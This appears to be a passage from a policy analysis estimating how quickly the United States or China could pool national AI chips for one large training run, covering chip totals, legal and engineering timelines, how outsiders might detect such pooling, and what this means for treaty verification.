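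Even less is known about China's sites. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database are Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia at 81,000, which is 7 per cent of Colossus 2's total.

The high case treats each of the ten clusters in the national hubs as one site, but a cluster can contain many separate data centres. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 60 "intelligent computing" centres, which are built for AI, in China in 2023. If that number hadn't changed since, each centre would have only about 30,000 H100-equivalents on average.

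It is also unclear how well Chinese chips would perform in a shared run. Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. But the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats this as a claim that needs testing. If the claim is true, a single Chinese site can already train a large model without Nvidia chips.

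China's main limit is the number of chips. If the government could use all 2.5 million with no losses, it could do 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, little more than one ordinary frontier run. The American total would be enough for about 16 such runs. Better laws or scheduling can't close that gap, and domestic production won't close it soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

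### From the order to the first stable step

| Task | Fast | Slow | When it can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order or contract | 1 week | 8 weeks | at once |
| Clearing the chips | 2 weeks | 12 weeks | when the owner accepts or loses in court |
| Linking the sites | 2 weeks | 26 weeks | planning at once, work on site after the order |
| Moving the code | none | 26 weeks | at once, on rented chips |
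| Trial runs | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | when two sites are clear and linked |

Most of these durations are guesses. The slow legal estimate matches the 55 days the Supreme Court took to rule on Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The fast estimate for linking assumes low-communication training over existing lines, and the slow one assumes leased fibre and new equipment. Digging new trenches would take longer still.

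Clearing, linking and coding can overlap, so only the longest of the three adds to the total. The fast path takes five weeks: one for the order, two to clear and link the sites, and two for trials. The slow path takes 42 weeks. If other states took a year to respond, the government would have 47 weeks left to train in the fast case and 10 in the slow one. It could cut the slow path to 34 weeks by starting on the code and the fibre while the lawyers were still in court.

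Moving the code is the hardest step to predict. Companies rarely publish how long it takes to move a large training system to another maker's chips, and the best-known attempt failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei chips but had gone back to Nvidia's, despite help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek had released R1 that January, so the attempt lasted seven months at most. One failure with immature software is weak evidence about a move from Nvidia chips to Google's, which developers have used to train frontier models for years. Anthropic already uses three makes of chip, so it would have a head start. But six months is a reasonable allowance for a developer that has used only one make.

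Completing one step on all the sites proves very little, because a mistake in how two makes of chip round numbers may show up only after thousands of steps. In a 100-day run with as many steps as DeepSeek-V3's, two weeks of trials would cover about 33,000 steps, or 14 per cent of the total. Engineers would probably test a smaller model first because each step takes less time.

On the slow path, the government might do better to wait for a larger campus. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Google's Goodnight site would reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, ten months from now. That is more than the low case provides, and the site would have one owner, one make of chip and no need for a long-distance network. A treaty that froze construction would remove this option. China has less to gain from waiting, because buildings at Horinger have taken about two years to build and bring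 into full operation, and each adds only tens of thousands of H100-equivalents.

### One giant run or many smaller jobs

Using a whole pool for a single pre-training run would usually be a mistake, because a frontier model also needs computing power for experiments, rollouts and synthetic training data. These don't require fast links between sites. Epoch AI expects rollouts and synthetic data to take much of the computing power in a run as large as its 23-site design.

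Suppose a government has the high case's 18 sites and has freed 7.3 million H100-equivalents. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading company uses a fifth of its computing for training. About half of Grok 4's training was pre-training. If the government gave pre-training between a fifth and a half of the pool, that would be 1.5 to 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which the two to five largest sites could supply. The other sites would only need to receive new versions of the model and send back text. This would avoid most of the efficiency loss, and the synchronised run would depend on far fewer sites.

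Experiments would also reduce the risk of the main run. Epoch AI points out that a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at the same time. A government could use such runs to compare designs before committing its largest campuses to one design for 100 days. Without these tests, it might discover a bad choice of data or model only near the end of a run several times larger than any before.

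After training, the 7.3 million H100-equivalents could hold around 290,000 independent copies of a trillion-parameter model, at about 25 H100s each. Smaller sites and inference chips outside the pool could run more copies.

One giant run makes sense mainly if a government believes that the size of pre-training determines who has the better model and that it already knows how to train at that scale. It would also need a model large enough to keep millions of chips busy.

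### What outsiders might notice

The clearest early signs of chips being diverted would probably be commercial. Cloud companies would cancel or delay bookings, chatbot providers would limit usage, and developers would postpone new models. Because so little capacity is idle, customers would notice a large diversion within days.

A small pooling effort might be mistaken for an ordinary shortage. In the low case, the government takes about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If sales have followed their trend, American buyers received more than that in an average month of 2026, so the effect would look like a month of late deliveries. Rental prices would rise, but they also rose in early 2026 because of strong demand alone.

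Satellite images show where data centres are more reliably than what they are used for. Epoch AI judged that buildings at Horinger were operating because blurred colours on the cooling fans showed that the fans were turning and, in one case, because cars were parked outside. The fans would turn whether the chips were being used for a state training run or a shopping assistant. Power capacity is also an imprecise guide to computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus first in the world by power capacity, ahead of Colossus 2, though New Carlisle has about a quarter less computing power. A site whose power draw stopped following its customers' daily habits would be more suspicious, but outsiders would need grid data to see this.

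New fibre would be easier to spot, because crews have to dig along hundreds of kilometres of road, states publish permits, and a few suppliers would receive very large orders for transceivers and amplifiers. But a government that used Decoupled DiLoCo could manage with existing connections, so the absence of digging would not rule out a pooled run.

People or court cases might reveal a project first. An American company that objected to an order would probably sue, and a Chinese mobilisation order would be public, though Beijing might proceed without one. In either country, a few hundred specialists would have to stop their usual work at about the same time, and their colleagues and competitors would notice. To check compliance with a treaty, inspectors with access to the largest sites and to cloud companies' booking records would be more useful than satellite pictures alone.

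### Comparing countries by their chips

The United States' national chip total is 12 to 16 times China's, but its lead for one training run is probably smaller. If both governments reached their high cases, the United States would have about four and a half times as much usable computing power as China. If both reached only their low cases, it would have about eight times as much. If China reached its high case while American courts and companies held the United States to its low one, China would be slightly ahead.

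That last combination is unlikely, because Beijing would have to merge ten clusters and several makes of chip with few losses while Washington failed to get even one more campus. But someone comparing only national totals would rule it out. The size of a state's five or ten largest sites, who owns them, what chips they use and how much of their work could stop are more useful than a national total for judging how large a model the state could train within a year. A national total is a better guide to how many copies of a finished model it could run.

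A treaty that capped each holder's chips but ignored how those chips are spread across sites would allow very different breakout times in countries with equal totals. Ten holders that each have 200,000 H100-equivalents on one campus could combine them far more easily than ten holders with the same number scattered over fifty small sites.
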